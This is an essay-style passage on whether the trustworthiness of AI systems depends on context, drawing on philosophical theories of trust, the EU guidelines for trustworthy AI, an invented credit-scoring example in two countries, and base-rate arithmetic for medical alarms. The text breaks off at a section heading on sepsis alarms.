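# Is AI trustworthiness context-dependent? Culture, institutions, academic disciplines and certification

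## What does it mean to call an AI system trustworthy?

Governments, companies and researchers use "trustworthy AI" to mean artificial intelligence that deserves people's trust. The phrase appears in laws, technical standards, opinion surveys and advertising. It usually describes the system itself, as "waterproof" describes a coat, but many researchers think trustworthiness also depends on where the system is used, who uses it and who assesses it. A program that reads chest X-rays might deserve the trust of doctors at the large hospital where its makers tested it, but not of doctors at a rural clinic with older machines. People in two countries might want different things from the same chatbot. A lawyer and a software engineer might inspect the same system and disagree about whether it passes because they are checking for different things.

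Cases like these could show that trustworthiness itself varies with the setting, or only that opinions about it do. Telling the two apart requires defining terms carefully. Philosophers have done much of this work, though they came to the subject late. In 1986 Annette Baier complained in *Trust and Antitrust* of a "strange silence" about trust in moral philosophy, and most of the debate since then has been about people, not machines.

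### Trust, trustworthiness and reliability

A passenger who falls asleep on a night train with her bag on the next seat shows the kind of everyday trust in strangers that Baier had in mind. Her trust is an attitude, in that she relies on the people around her and accepts the risk that one of them will let her down. Their trustworthiness depends on what they are like, so an honest passenger deserves her trust even if she is too worried to sleep. If an interviewer had asked her to rate how honest the other passengers looked, her answer would have recorded perceived trustworthiness, which can be high for a thief who dresses well. The alarm clock that wakes her before her stop is reliable, meaning that it regularly does what she expects of it.

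People's trust does not always match trustworthiness. Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill on two errors: deceivers win trust that they do not deserve, and trustworthy people fail to get trust that they do. Good evidence makes these errors less likely but does not rule them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* calls trust justified when it is rational, for instance because good evidence supports it, and well-grounded when the other party really is trustworthy. The victim of a skilled forger can have justified trust that is not well-grounded. The distinction matters for AI because so much of the evidence comes from surveys, which measure people's trust. Most people in a country may say that they trust a medical chatbot even if its advice is bad.

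Calling the honest passenger merely reliable would leave something out, because most philosophers think trust is reliance with something added. They usually test for the addition by looking at how people react when things go wrong. An alarm clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner, but it does not betray her. Baier used the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours treated him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down. In her other example, someone has poisoned food in the local shop. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and they count on newly appointed guards to frighten off the poisoner. They still rely on the shop's food being safe, but they have stopped trusting.

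People also rarely trust anyone with everything. Baier treated trust as a three-place relation, in which one person trusts another with a particular thing the first person values. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter, however kind his intentions. Some philosophers reject this three-place account. Paul Faulkner, whose argument appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, points to infants, who trust their mothers with no particular task in mind. For AI systems, though, Baier's version seems right, since people use them for jobs and they do some jobs much better than others. On that view, asking whether an AI system is trustworthy means asking whether it can be trusted with a particular job.

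### What the extra ingredient might be

Philosophers disagree about what trustworthiness adds to reliability, and the answer decides whether a machine could have it.

The political theorist Russell Hardin explained trustworthiness in terms of self-interest. In the definition that InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes from his 2002 book, one person trusts another because the other values their continuing relationship and so "encapsulates" her interests in his own. A garage that wants its customers back next year fits this description, and the account explains how people who know little of each other's character manage to do business. But the definition also counts as trustworthy an employer described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. He values the relationship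 and looks after most of their interests, and he can ignore the one he is violating as long as they do not find out. Most people would say that he is merely reliable.

Baier's own answer was goodwill. We can rely on a shopkeeper who guards against poisoners to protect his profits, and we can trust him if he also wants his customers to come to no harm. On this view, betrayal hurts because the injured party was counting on the other person to care. But people trust strangers without presuming much goodwill, and goodwill does not always suffice. Karen Jones pointed out that we can expect someone to be reliably benevolent towards us and still not trust them, because we would not want to depend on the values behind their benevolence. Some philosophers have responded by making shared values or norms part of what a truster expects. Trustworthiness could then depend on context, since the same person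 could be trustworthy for somebody who shares their values and not for somebody who does not.

On Katherine Hawley's account, a person is trustworthy in some respect if she does what she has a commitment to do, whatever her motives. Her example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, is a colleague who always brings too much lunch to work. Somebody who eats the leftovers every day is only relying on the colleague's poor judgement of quantities. If the two enjoy eating together and discuss the next day's menu, something like a commitment develops, and the colleague should apologise if there is no food one day. Hawley counted unspoken and even unwelcome commitments, as well as those that come with a role. Andrew Kirton has replied with the story of a sailor whose ship had sunk. The sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, because the officers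 were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men struggled in the water. He felt betrayed when the rescuers followed their duty, so in this case he had trusted them to act against their commitment.

Accounts of trustworthiness that require a motive are hard to apply to AI. A program that sorts loan applications has no stake in its relationship with the applicants and no goodwill towards them. One can instead apply Hardin's account to the company that sells the program, which does want its customers to renew. But the employer's case then applies to the company too, since it can keep its customers content while neglecting an interest that they do not know is at risk, such as what happens to their data. Hawley's account is easier to apply to AI because it concerns only conduct, provided that someone can say where a program's commitments come from.

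### Trusting a machine or only relying on it

Many philosophers conclude that "trustworthy AI" is a confusion. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) set out the reasoning, which they do not accept, in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*. On this view, a thing is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or honours moral obligations towards the person trusting it. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations, so they cannot be trustworthy. They cannot be untrustworthy either, because neither word applies to them. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

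Ryan lists five components of trust between people: confidence that the other party will act, belief in their competence, vulnerability to them, the possibility of betrayal, and a motive of the right kind. People can have confidence in an AI system, the system can be competent, and people are vulnerable to it, but Ryan argues that the last two components are missing. He says an AI system that fails can disappoint people but not betray them, just as an owner is disappointed when a computer will not start, a lift is out of order or a dog tears up the couch. It also cannot act from goodwill, because a person of goodwill cares that someone is counting on them, and nothing matters to a program in that way. In his view, replacing goodwill with obligation does not help, because trust of that kind needs a party whom we can hold responsible.

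The practical worry behind this is that if people say a self-driving car broke their trust when it crashed, they overlook the manufacturer's responsibility. Ryan would rather speak of "reliable AI" and keep "trustworthy" for the organisations that build and use it, and the people in them. For example, a user of the auction site eBay relies on its algorithms but trusts the company. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion about medicine, and *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats talk of trusting AI as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it. Ryan confined his argument to AI for specific tasks and set general AI aside as speculative. Systems in use today are far more general than the ones he considered, but it is not obvious that this affects his argument, because having a wider range of skills does not make a system able to care or be blamed.

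Others still call AI systems trustworthy but change the theory of what that means. The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, whose account *Beyond the algorithm* examines, hold that trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and that an AI system gets its obligations from its functions. They prefer this to Hawley's account, which is based on commitments, because a system can be badly designed. If a program's commitments come from its design, a cancer detector whose designers left out the most ordinary tumours meets all its commitments even though it misses those tumours. Andrea Ferrario and co-authors propose, more modestly, that a physician trusts a medical system when she is willing to rely on it without gathering further information about how well it works. This definition is easy to apply, but it makes trust little more than reliance without checking. Zanotti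 and colleagues themselves treat trust in AI and trust between people as two notions with a common core.

This disagreement is partly about words, and ordinary speech will not settle it, since people say that they trust their scales and rely on their cardiologist. Ryan's point about responsibility is about more than words, but Simion and Kelp's view is compatible with blaming the manufacturer.

Context matters whether Ryan or Simion and Kelp are right. If Ryan is right, we still have to ask what the X-ray program is reliable at, on which patients and with which machines, and whether the hospital that runs it deserves those patients' trust. If Simion and Kelp are right, an AI system's obligations depend on what it is for, so a tool that decides which emergency patient a doctor sees first has heavier obligations than a spelling checker.

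### Lists of requirements

Policymakers have mostly gone around this debate and written lists. The best known is in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the work of the expert group on which Metzinger sat. Trustworthy AI, according to the group, should be lawful, ethical and robust, and should meet seven requirements:

- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and keep proper control of the system.
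- Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and reproducible, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: its operators protect personal data and look after the quality of the data and access to it.
- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, know its limits, and get explanations suited to them.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone, whatever their disabilities.
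- Societal and environmental well-being: it benefits all human beings, future generations included, and is environmentally sustainable.
- Accountability: someone answers for the outcomes, auditors can examine the system, and there is adequate redress.

In July 2020, after a trial period open to anyone interested, the group turned the requirements into a checklist that developers and users of AI can use to assess their own systems. Other bodies have drawn up much the same requirements. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an emerging consensus on principles across the EU guidelines, the British approach and the framework of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

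Several of the seven requirements depend on the organisation around an AI system and not just its software. Software alone can't provide redress, and oversight needs a person with the time and authority to intervene. The list therefore already covers the organisation, where Ryan wanted attention to go. Oversight also shows why trust should be distinguished from trustworthiness. Past a certain point, the more closely people monitor someone, the less they are trusting them, so oversight can help make a system worth relying on even though the person overseeing it trusts it less.

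Simion and Kelp object that a list of this kind does not explain why its items belong on it, such as why it should include explainability or whether it should also include transparency. Without such reasons, a list that fits familiar cases may misclassify unfamiliar ones, counting untrustworthy systems as trustworthy or the reverse. They also doubt that such lists can distinguish trustworthy systems from merely reliable ones.

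Developers can use a list of requirements, and people who will never agree on a theory of trust can agree on the items. But the objection to lists matters when a system moves to a new setting. If two requirements conflict there, or one seems irrelevant, somebody has to decide how much each matters, and the list contains no principle for deciding. Much of what the European guidelines require also depends on the setting. "Lawful" means something different in each jurisdiction, robustness includes the system's social environment, and an explanation has to suit the person who receives it.

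### What counts as context

Context is the setting in which people use or judge a system, including the task. Socio-cultural context consists of the languages, values and expectations of the people who use the system or live with its decisions. Zanotti and colleagues caution that trust in real life may vary between cultures in ways that a philosophical definition does not capture. Baier's example of a babysitter suggests how trustworthiness might vary too. Baier assumed that normal people pick up the cues that mark the limits of what others have entrusted to them, but it is plausible that a newcomer from another country would sometimes misread them.

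Institutional context is the organisation that runs the system, the rules it works under, the people who check the results and the remedies available to anyone the system harms. A hospital might have a doctor review every output of a model, while an insurer might let the same model reject claims without human review.

Disciplinary context is the academic field or profession of whoever assesses the system. Unlike the other two contexts, it can change while the system, its users and its owner stay the same. A computer scientist may measure error rates, while a lawyer looks for compliance and a psychologist asks whether users see ability, benevolence and integrity in the system. Responsible AI UK finds that translating regulation into the language and requirements of computer science invites ambiguity, and that in healthcare and law it can be unclear what responsible design looks like in practice.

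## In what ways could trustworthiness depend on context?

People who say that the trustworthiness of AI depends on context can mean at least four things:

- The perception claim: people in different settings trust the same system to different degrees.
- The performance claim: the same system behaves better or worse in different settings.
- The standards claim: what a system must do to deserve trust differs between settings.
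- The meaning claim: different groups use the word "trustworthy" for different things.

Researchers have made all of these claims. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) makes the standards claim. It treats trustworthiness as "compositional and context-dependent", meaning that it consists of characteristics such as safety and privacy and that the right mix varies with the context. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025) supports the meaning claim by reporting that trust and trustworthiness mean different things in government, in industry and in several research fields. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) describes a body of work that treats trust in AI as "situated, negotiated, and contingent" and dependent on things like a system's interface and people's past dealings with institutions. This work is mostly about trust, so it belongs with the perception claim.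 Engineers tend to think first of the performance claim, because they expect a model to do worse on data unlike its training data.

### One credit model in two countries

Suppose a company sells a model that uses an application form to predict whether someone will repay a loan. Banks in two invented countries, Norland and Sudland, run identical code. We can add details that make any one of the four claims true of the model and the other three false.

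For the perception claim, imagine that Sudland's newspapers have spent a year on a scandal about a different lender's software. Two thirds of Norlanders would let the model decide on their loan, but only a quarter of Sudlanders would. The model makes equally few mistakes in both countries, applicants are entitled to the same things from it, and everybody means the same by "trustworthy", so it deserves as much trust in Sudland as in Norland. But as *Beyond Abstract Compliance* points out, people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination can rationally distrust AI systems that comply with every formal principle. The Sudlanders' distrust can likewise be reasonable given what they have lived through, even though it is wrong about this model.

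Suppose instead that there was no scandal, but the model gives a lot of weight to years in a salaried job. That predicts repayment well in Norland, but in Sudland most people do seasonal work, and many who have never drawn a salary repay on time. In both countries the model should reject no more than one in twenty of the applicants who would have repaid. It rejects one in thirty of them in Norland and one in six in Sudland. Nobody in Sudland has noticed, because rejected applicants never get the chance to show that they would have repaid. People therefore trust the model equally in both countries, and only the performance claim is true in this case.

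For the standards claim, suppose the model makes the same few mistakes everywhere, but Sudland's law gives anyone who is refused a loan the right to a reason she can act on. Norland has no such law. Few Sudlanders have heard of their new right, so public trust is the same in both countries. The model produces only a number, so it meets Norland's requirements but not Sudland's, even though it behaves the same way in both.

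The meaning claim is true if people in different contexts define "trustworthy" differently, even if nothing else differs. Suppose Norland's inspectors call a model trustworthy if its scores are accurate, and Sudland's inspectors call it trustworthy if its owner keeps applicants' data private. In both countries, the scores are accurate and the owner sells the data to advertisers. Norland's inspectors report that the model is trustworthy and Sudland's report that it is not, only because they define the word differently.

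Only the performance and standards claims are about trustworthiness itself. The perception claim is about people's attitudes, and the meaning claim is about a word. Real cases will usually mix these claims, so a survey result can be mistaken for evidence that trustworthiness varies. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, propose a test that helps to distinguish them. Researchers measure how much people trust a model, change how well it works, for instance by handicapping it, and then measure their trust again. If people's trust does not change, it was not a response to the model's trustworthiness. It may have come from a polished interface, which expensive systems tend to have whether or not they make good predictions. In the scandal story, Sudlanders would probably keep distrusting the model even after its makers had halved its error rate.

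### Trustworthy for whom, and with what?

Baier's three-place relation was a theory of trust, and in 2012 Karen Jones gave a matching definition of trustworthiness. Person B is trustworthy with respect to person A in a domain of interaction D if and only if two conditions hold. B is competent in D, and if A were to count on B in D, B would treat that as a compelling reason to do what A is counting on her to do.

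In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a draft of the same work, Jones explains that a stronger reason can outweigh a compelling one, but not easily. The definition describes a disposition, so B can be trustworthy even if A never calls on her. Jones also explains why the definition must include A. Some theorists call a person trustworthy whenever she is likely enough to do the action, whatever her reasons. Their account relates a person to an action and leaves out anyone who trusts her. It also groups together people who act from fear, habit, vanity or goodwill, and Jones thinks such a mixed category explains nothing and gives us no idea how to encourage its members.

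Keeping A in the definition means that B has to recognise when A is counting on her, and for what. B becomes a busybody if she sees expectations everywhere, and keeps letting people down if she misses them. Recognising expectations correctly takes social knowledge, so Jones thinks that even well-meaning people can find it hard to be trustworthy across radically different cultures.

A credit model cannot meet Jones's second condition, because it does not weigh reasons. But it still makes sense to ask who is relying on it and for what. Jacovi and colleagues note that a loan officer and an applicant run different risks with the same model. The officer risks lending to someone who defaults, while the applicant risks being refused a loan she deserves or charged too much interest. A cautious model that rejects every doubtful case could deserve the officer's trust but not the applicant's.

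*Contextual Trust* (Kearns, 2022), a Stanford undergraduate thesis, describes trust as a four-place relation: A trusts B to do X in context C. Kearns lent a car to an English friend who had just earned an American licence in a quiet suburb, and the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Kearns still trusts the friend to drive alone in the suburb, but not in the city. The truster, the driver and the action are the same in both cases, so a three-place relation that leaves out context does not seem to be enough.

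In Kearns's definition, C contains only facts about A, including A's beliefs about B, about the action, and about how B has done it elsewhere. It does not contain the streets, the weather, or facts about B that A has never heard of. This is sensible for a theory of trust, since nobody's trust can respond to a worn brake pad they don't know about. But it means that the formula does not yet cover trustworthiness. The worn pad makes a car less trustworthy whether or not the owner has noticed it, so a formula for trustworthiness would have to include the state of the brakes in C.

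Kearns considers the objection that C is unnecessary because we could describe the action more finely, as "driving in the city at night", and replies that A's beliefs about B are not part of anything B does. That reply works for trust, but I see no equivalent for trustworthiness, where the relevant facts fit easily into the description of the task, as in "scoring loan applicants in Sudland". It makes little difference whether we give trustworthiness three places or four, as long as we include the setting.

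Some philosophers reject this approach. Domenicucci and Holton hold that trust is fundamentally a two-place relation, like love or friendship. A person loves her friends, not her friends with respect to a domain. Jones herself has some sympathy for this objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued in 2004 that three-place analyses miss "basal trust", a basic kind of trust that terror often undermines. *Trust within Limits* (2018) replies to Domenicucci and Holton that trusting someone in a domain is the basic notion, partly because people who trust wisely distinguish finely between people and between the things they entrust to them.

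Kelsall (2022), in *‘Trusting-to’ and ‘Trusting-as’*, combines the two ideas. People trust each other to do particular things, but they also trust each other as, for example, friends or colleagues, and the relationship determines whether trustworthiness requires a particular motive. In one of Kelsall's cases, Charlie keeps John's secret only because John is rich and well connected. John thinks they are close friends and would be hurt to learn Charlie's motive. If Charlie were John's lawyer, the motive would matter much less.

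Even if the two-place view is right about people, it does little to weaken the idea that an AI system's trustworthiness depends on context. A loan applicant has nothing like a friendship with a credit model. Either she does not trust it in the relevant sense, which is close to Ryan's conclusion, or she trusts it in a sense that the two-place view does not describe. A theory of trust also need not settle the structure of trustworthiness. Carter observes in *Trust and Trustworthiness* that philosophers have mostly studied trust with three places ("she trusts him with the loan") and trustworthiness with only one ("he is trustworthy"). People also talk about AI systems in the one-place way, and a theory should explain what they mean.

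### From functions to obligations

Simion and Kelp's theory does this, and it starts with functions. Every artefact has a design function, which is whatever its designers intended it to do. Many artefacts also have an etiological function, which comes from their history. Cutting is the etiological function of a knife because knives have cut things in the past, which benefited people and helps explain why knives still exist.

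A thing's function sets a standard for how it should work. A heart that stops beating at a normal rate is not working as a heart should. An AI system's obligations also come from its function. If the designers' intentions conflict with the system's history, its obligations depend on the history. For example, a cancer detector whose designers left out ordinary tumours still ought to find them, because finding tumours is why cancer detectors continue to exist.

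A system is more trustworthy at a task the stronger its disposition to fulfil these obligations, and it is maximally trustworthy if that disposition is as strong as possible.

Context enters when somebody ignores the degrees and simply calls a system trustworthy. It selects which tasks matter, which Simion and Kelp call breadth, and how strong the disposition has to be for each task, which they call depth. Leaving aside a refinement that lets a system qualify by more than one set of tasks, the rule in symbols is:

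"x is trustworthy" is true in context c if and only if s(x, φ) ≥ θ(c, φ) for every task φ in Φ(c).

Here s(x, φ) is the strength of system x's disposition to meet its obligations in task φ, Φ(c) is the set of tasks that context c selects, and θ(c, φ) is the strength that the context requires for task φ.

Suppose the credit model has a strength of 0.95 at ranking applicants by risk and 0.2 at giving reasons. The bank's auditors want to know whether it can do a first sort of the applications, so they care only about ranking, where they require at least 0.9. A consumer lawyer requires at least 0.8 on both tasks. When the auditors say that the model is trustworthy and the lawyer says that it is not, both statements are true. What counts as trustworthy can still vary when a role is named. In Simion and Kelp's own example, the patients of a physician, Ann, and the stakeholders of her hospital may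 have different tasks in mind when they ask whether she is a trustworthy physician.

The context in this rule is the conversation in which somebody calls the system trustworthy, not the place where the system runs. The auditors and the lawyer could be in the same office in Norland. Separately, what a system owes varies because different kinds of system have different functions. Simion and Kelp think that a credit-scoring system plausibly owes people explanations, because someone refused a mortgage needs to know why in order to improve her score. A diagnostic system may not owe patients much explanation, because explanations are meant to produce understanding, and a lay person will not gain much understanding of a complicated diagnosis however long the explanation is.

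The contrast is useful, but its medical half is open to dispute. A patient might want reasons so that she can choose between treatments or ask for a second opinion, and she can do both without understanding the pathology. Doctors also use diagnostic systems, and they can understand more than patients can. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, uses medicine as the example of a field where explanations matter, since people consider them critical in intensive care and much less pertinent for spam filters. Both positions can be right if clinicians are owed explanations and patients are not. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, describes a further dispute over whether anyone can appropriately trust a system that nobody can explain. Baron thinks that a good track record can be enough, while Fan thinks that opacity rules out appropriate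 trust. Robertson argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

A bigger problem for the theory is that a system can fulfil its function and still treat people badly. YouTube's recommender system exists because it keeps people watching and so earns advertising revenue. It has done this partly by recommending conspiracy videos, and the theory seems to count it as highly trustworthy for that. Simion and Kelp could say that only functions of representing the world accurately, such as finding tumours, create the relevant obligations, but then it is unclear how a program that writes useful code could be trustworthy. Credit scoring raises a similar problem. Scoring systems survive because they make money for lenders, who can profit while refusing many people who would have repaid. One suggested repair is to derive a system's obligations from the norms that should govern its role in a social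 practice, such as lending. This would make context more important, because lending practices differ from place to place. The debate continues, and Kelp and Simion (2024) have replied to four commentators in *Trustworthy AI*.

### Trustworthiness as keeping a contract

Jacovi and colleagues avoid the question of where obligations come from by asking people to write them down. They define an AI model as trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain that contract. A contract is any specified behaviour that somebody finds useful, such as "do not discriminate by race", and each of the European Commission's seven requirements can supply one. A user trusts the model with respect to a contract if she believes the model will maintain it and accepts the risk that it will not.

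Their treatment of accuracy shows why the contract has to be explicit. Suppose a credit model is right half the time, no better than a coin toss, but an explanation of how it works shows that it is usually right about some groups of applicants and usually wrong about others. The explanation doesn't change the model's overall accuracy, but it lets a user tell when to believe the model. The model fails the contract "be right about applicants in general" but might fulfil the contract "be right about applicants of this kind".

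Contracts include the context of use, even where the wording does not mention it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a medical classifier that does well on samples like its training data and poorly on samples with features that were rare there. The contract "classify these samples correctly" is worded the same in both cases. They also warn that a test may measure the wrong thing. Fairness has several mathematical definitions. No system can satisfy all of them, and none captures everything people mean by the word, so anyone who writes "be fair" into a contract still has to choose a definition.

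Ferrario collects all of a system's contracts into what he calls its trustworthiness profile and adds a function that gives its level of trustworthiness at each moment. In a toy example, the only contract is to keep accuracy at or above 90 per cent. The level is 1 if the system does so, 0.5 if accuracy is between 70 and 90 per cent, and 0 if it is lower. If the credit model is 93 per cent accurate in Norland and 75 per cent accurate in Sudland, its level is 1 in Norland and 0.5 in Sudland. The profile itself depends on the organisations and societies that design and use the system, because they decide which capabilities the system must have.

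Contracts are easier to check than functions, because the company and the bank can agree on a number and anyone with the data can see whether the model reaches it. But applicants usually have no part in writing the contract. A bank could draft one that doesn't cover wrongful refusals, and the model could meet it fully. On this definition the model would be trustworthy to that contract, but an applicant still wouldn't know whether she should trust it. Answering that requires deciding which contracts the system ought to have, which is again a question about obligations.

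### The argument for context-dependence

Despite their differences, these accounts support a common argument:

1. A system is trustworthy if it can be counted on to meet what it owes.
2. What it owes depends on what people use it for, who they are, and the norms of the place.
3. Whether it meets what it owes depends on its surroundings.
4. So the same system can be trustworthy in one setting and not in another.

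If trustworthiness means meeting one's obligations, it depends on context as long as either the obligations or the ability to meet them varies with context. The seasonal workers in Sudland illustrate variation in ability, since the model owed everyone the same but the surroundings differed. The right to a reason illustrates variation in obligations, because the model owed more while behaving the same way. Anyone who accepts this definition of trustworthiness but rejects the conclusion has to show that neither kind of variation ever happens.

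Many philosophers would dispute the starting point because they think trustworthiness also requires a motive, such as goodwill. This matters less than one might expect. Even if trustworthiness requires goodwill, a party that fails to meet its obligations is still untrustworthy. If AI systems cannot have goodwill, none of them is trustworthy anywhere, and there is no variation to explain. But we could then make the same argument about which systems are worth relying on, and a bank in Sudland would face the same decision. Carter's work suggests a different correction. If a borrower repays a loan only because a third party has threatened him, the lender gets her money but the borrower has not shown himself trustworthy. Nor has a model that gets a month's applications right by luck. Trustworthiness therefore depends on a stable ability to meet obligations, not on a run of good results.

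It is easy to accept that the requirements for a trustworthy system depend on its use. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* gives the example of a program that detects intruders on a computer network. Even perfectly accurate warnings are useless if they arrive too late, so the program must be fast, while a bank could wait until the next morning for a credit score. It is harder to accept that the requirements also depend on local norms. Suppose Sudland has a custom of refusing loans to married women unless their husbands agree. A model that enforces the custom conforms to a local norm, but it would be strange to say that the women are therefore owed less.

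Local norms can affect what an obligation requires without being its source, and the argument for context-dependence relies only on this weaker claim. Drivers everywhere have a duty not to endanger each other, which requires them to keep left in Japan and right in France. A duty to treat loan applicants fairly might likewise require written reasons in countries where applicants can take those reasons to court, and human review where they cannot. Some obligations may be the same everywhere, but the argument requires only that others differ.

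Experiments can show whether surroundings affect performance, and some have tested medical and other systems in new places. There is also a philosophical objection to context-dependence: if trustworthiness is a disposition, and the code is the same in both countries, the disposition may be the same too. A vase packed in foam is as fragile as a vase on a shelf, although it is less likely to break. Simion and Kelp's theory might seem to support this objection, because they define proper functioning by what works in normal conditions, and conditions in Sudland may not be normal for a model that learned from Norlanders.

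The objection is right that the model does not change when it crosses the border. But the Sudland bank wants to know whether the model can score Sudlanders well, and it cannot, wherever it is running. The model has always been trustworthy for scoring Norlanders and untrustworthy for scoring Sudlanders, just as a key that opens a door in Norland but not one in Sudland had both properties before anyone moved it. If Sudland is outside the model's normal conditions, the bank that bought it may be to blame rather than the company that built it, but the model's scores for Sudlanders are still untrustworthy.

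The argument also assumes that the same system is used in both places. Ferrario's theory casts doubt on this. He proposes that two AI systems of the same kind are identical at a given time if and only if they have the same technical function, the same trustworthiness profile and the same level of trustworthiness. In one of his examples, a company takes a chatbot into a second, more politically sensitive country, where engineers retrain it on regional data, add content moderation and write a new user-safety contract. The chief executive calls it another version of the same product, but the engineers say there are now two systems. Ferrario thinks the engineers may be right on metaphysical grounds.

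The engineers changed the chatbot, whereas the credit model has the same code at both banks. But Ferrario's criterion would still count the credit model as two systems, because its level of trustworthiness differs between the banks. One system could then never be trustworthy in one place and not in another, simply because of how the theory counts systems. The theory has other surprising results. Two parcel-sorting machines with different software count as identical if their profiles and levels match, and a system whose level falls far enough ceases to exist, so strictly nobody can say it has become less trustworthy. Ferrario suggests defining levels so that small changes do not matter, and he limits the criterion to societies with comparable standards. For buyers and regulators, counting by the code seems simpler, since the company sells the same product to both banks and will want to use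 the same test results for both sales.

Other writers would also assess the people and institutions around the code. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), a reply to Simion and Kelp, holds that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy agents around it. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* similarly reports the view that people trust whole arrangements of institutions, professionals and accountability mechanisms, rather than an AI system alone. If what deserves trust is the model together with the bank and the ombudsman, then Norland and Sudland have different arrangements, and one could be trustworthy while the other is not. This changes how we state the conclusion, but a Sudlander still cannot infer from the Norlanders' good experience that she should trust the system her own bank runs.

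### Context, opinion and relativism

Trustworthiness can depend on context without being a matter of opinion. The safe dose of a medicine depends on the patient's weight, but not on what the patient thinks the safe dose is. Similarly, the credit model would still reject seasonal workers who would have repaid, even if every Sudlander believed the model was accurate. Opinions can be part of the context, though. If Sudlanders distrust the bank and leave half the form blank, the model's predictions may get worse. Their distrust would then help make the model untrustworthy, but only because it left the model with less data.

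Once we specify the task and setting, the answer to whether a system is trustworthy may be the same for everyone who asks. Suppose a model is trustworthy for scoring loan applications in Norland but not in Sudland. A Sudlander can know both facts as well as a Norlander can, and the facts don't conflict because they concern different settings.

*Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* argues that no framework can list the dimensions of context in advance, because people produce and maintain contexts through what they do on particular occasions. If so, we may never be able to describe a setting completely. For example, a loan officer in a Sudland village might start to ignore the model for farmers she knows, which nobody describing the setting beforehand would have included. This is a good reason to doubt predictions about how a system will perform in a new place. But there can still be a fact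 about how well the model served those farmers, even if nobody could have specified it beforehand.

Simion and Kelp's view adds a further kind of dependence, which philosophers call contextualism. The idea is that the sentence "the model is trustworthy" can express different claims in different conversations, much as "she is tall" does among jockeys and among basketball players. This explains how the auditors and the lawyer could both speak truly. One objection is that the lawyer seems to contradict the auditors, but on this view she does not. A contextualist can answer that they really disagree about which tasks the bank ought to care about. What a speaker says is still true or false for everybody once we know which tasks and thresholds she has in mind.

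A relativist has to go further. Suppose that Norlanders and Sudlanders agree that the model wrongly refuses one in six of Sudland's good payers. They also agree about who suffers, what the law is and what "trustworthy" means, and they have the same tasks in mind. They still disagree about whether one in six is too many for the model to deserve trust. The relativist claims that they really disagree about the same question and that neither side is mistaken, because "one in six is too many" is true relative to one culture's standards and false relative to the other's.

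Survey answers, error rates and laws can all vary even if there is one correct answer for each setting, so evidence that they vary does not establish relativism. The relativist would also have to rule out two simpler explanations of the dispute. One side might be wrong about what fairness to borrowers requires, or the two sides might be using different thresholds without realising it, in which case contextualism is enough to explain the dispute. Simion and Kelp's theory and that of Jacovi and colleagues both allow trustworthiness to vary a great deal with context without relying on relativism.

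## Does a test result from one setting hold in another?

The seasonal workers of Sudland are fictional, but hospitals have had the same problem with real software. A company tests a model on one group of patients, reports a good score, and sells the model to hospitals with different patients, equipment and habits. Researchers can check whether the score holds by repeating the test there. They have done this often in medicine and are starting to do it with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

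A test score can fail to hold in a new setting because the system behaves differently there, as the credit model did with applicants who had never drawn a salary. It can also fail because the system behaves the same way in a place where the right answer is different. A program that hides offensive comments could hide the same comments in two countries and be right in only one, because a word that is an insult in one is a joke between friends in the other. Retesting with local data and the old answer key would reveal a change in behaviour, but not a change in the right answer.

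### Rare conditions and false alarms

Even a program with the same error rates everywhere can be worth relying on in one clinic and not in another. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of the people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90 per cent of the people who don't (its specificity). A specialist clinic runs it on 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the disease. It correctly flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800, so about 69 per cent of the 260 people it flags have the disease. A village clinic runs it on 1,000 people, of whom 20 have the disease. It correctly flags 18 of them and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980, so about 16 per cent of the 116 people it flags have the disease.

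In symbols, if p is the share of people who have the disease, the share of alarms that are correct is:

sensitivity × p ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

A doctor at the specialist clinic can assume that an alarm is probably right. A village nurse who assumed the same would send more than five healthy people to hospital for every ill one. But an all-clear is more reliable in the village, where 2 in 884 are wrong, than at the specialist clinic, where 20 in 740 are wrong. The program is 90 per cent accurate overall in both places, so a buyer who knows only that number can't tell how far to trust an alarm or an all-clear.

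This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the program moves. Often they don't.

### An alarm for sepsis

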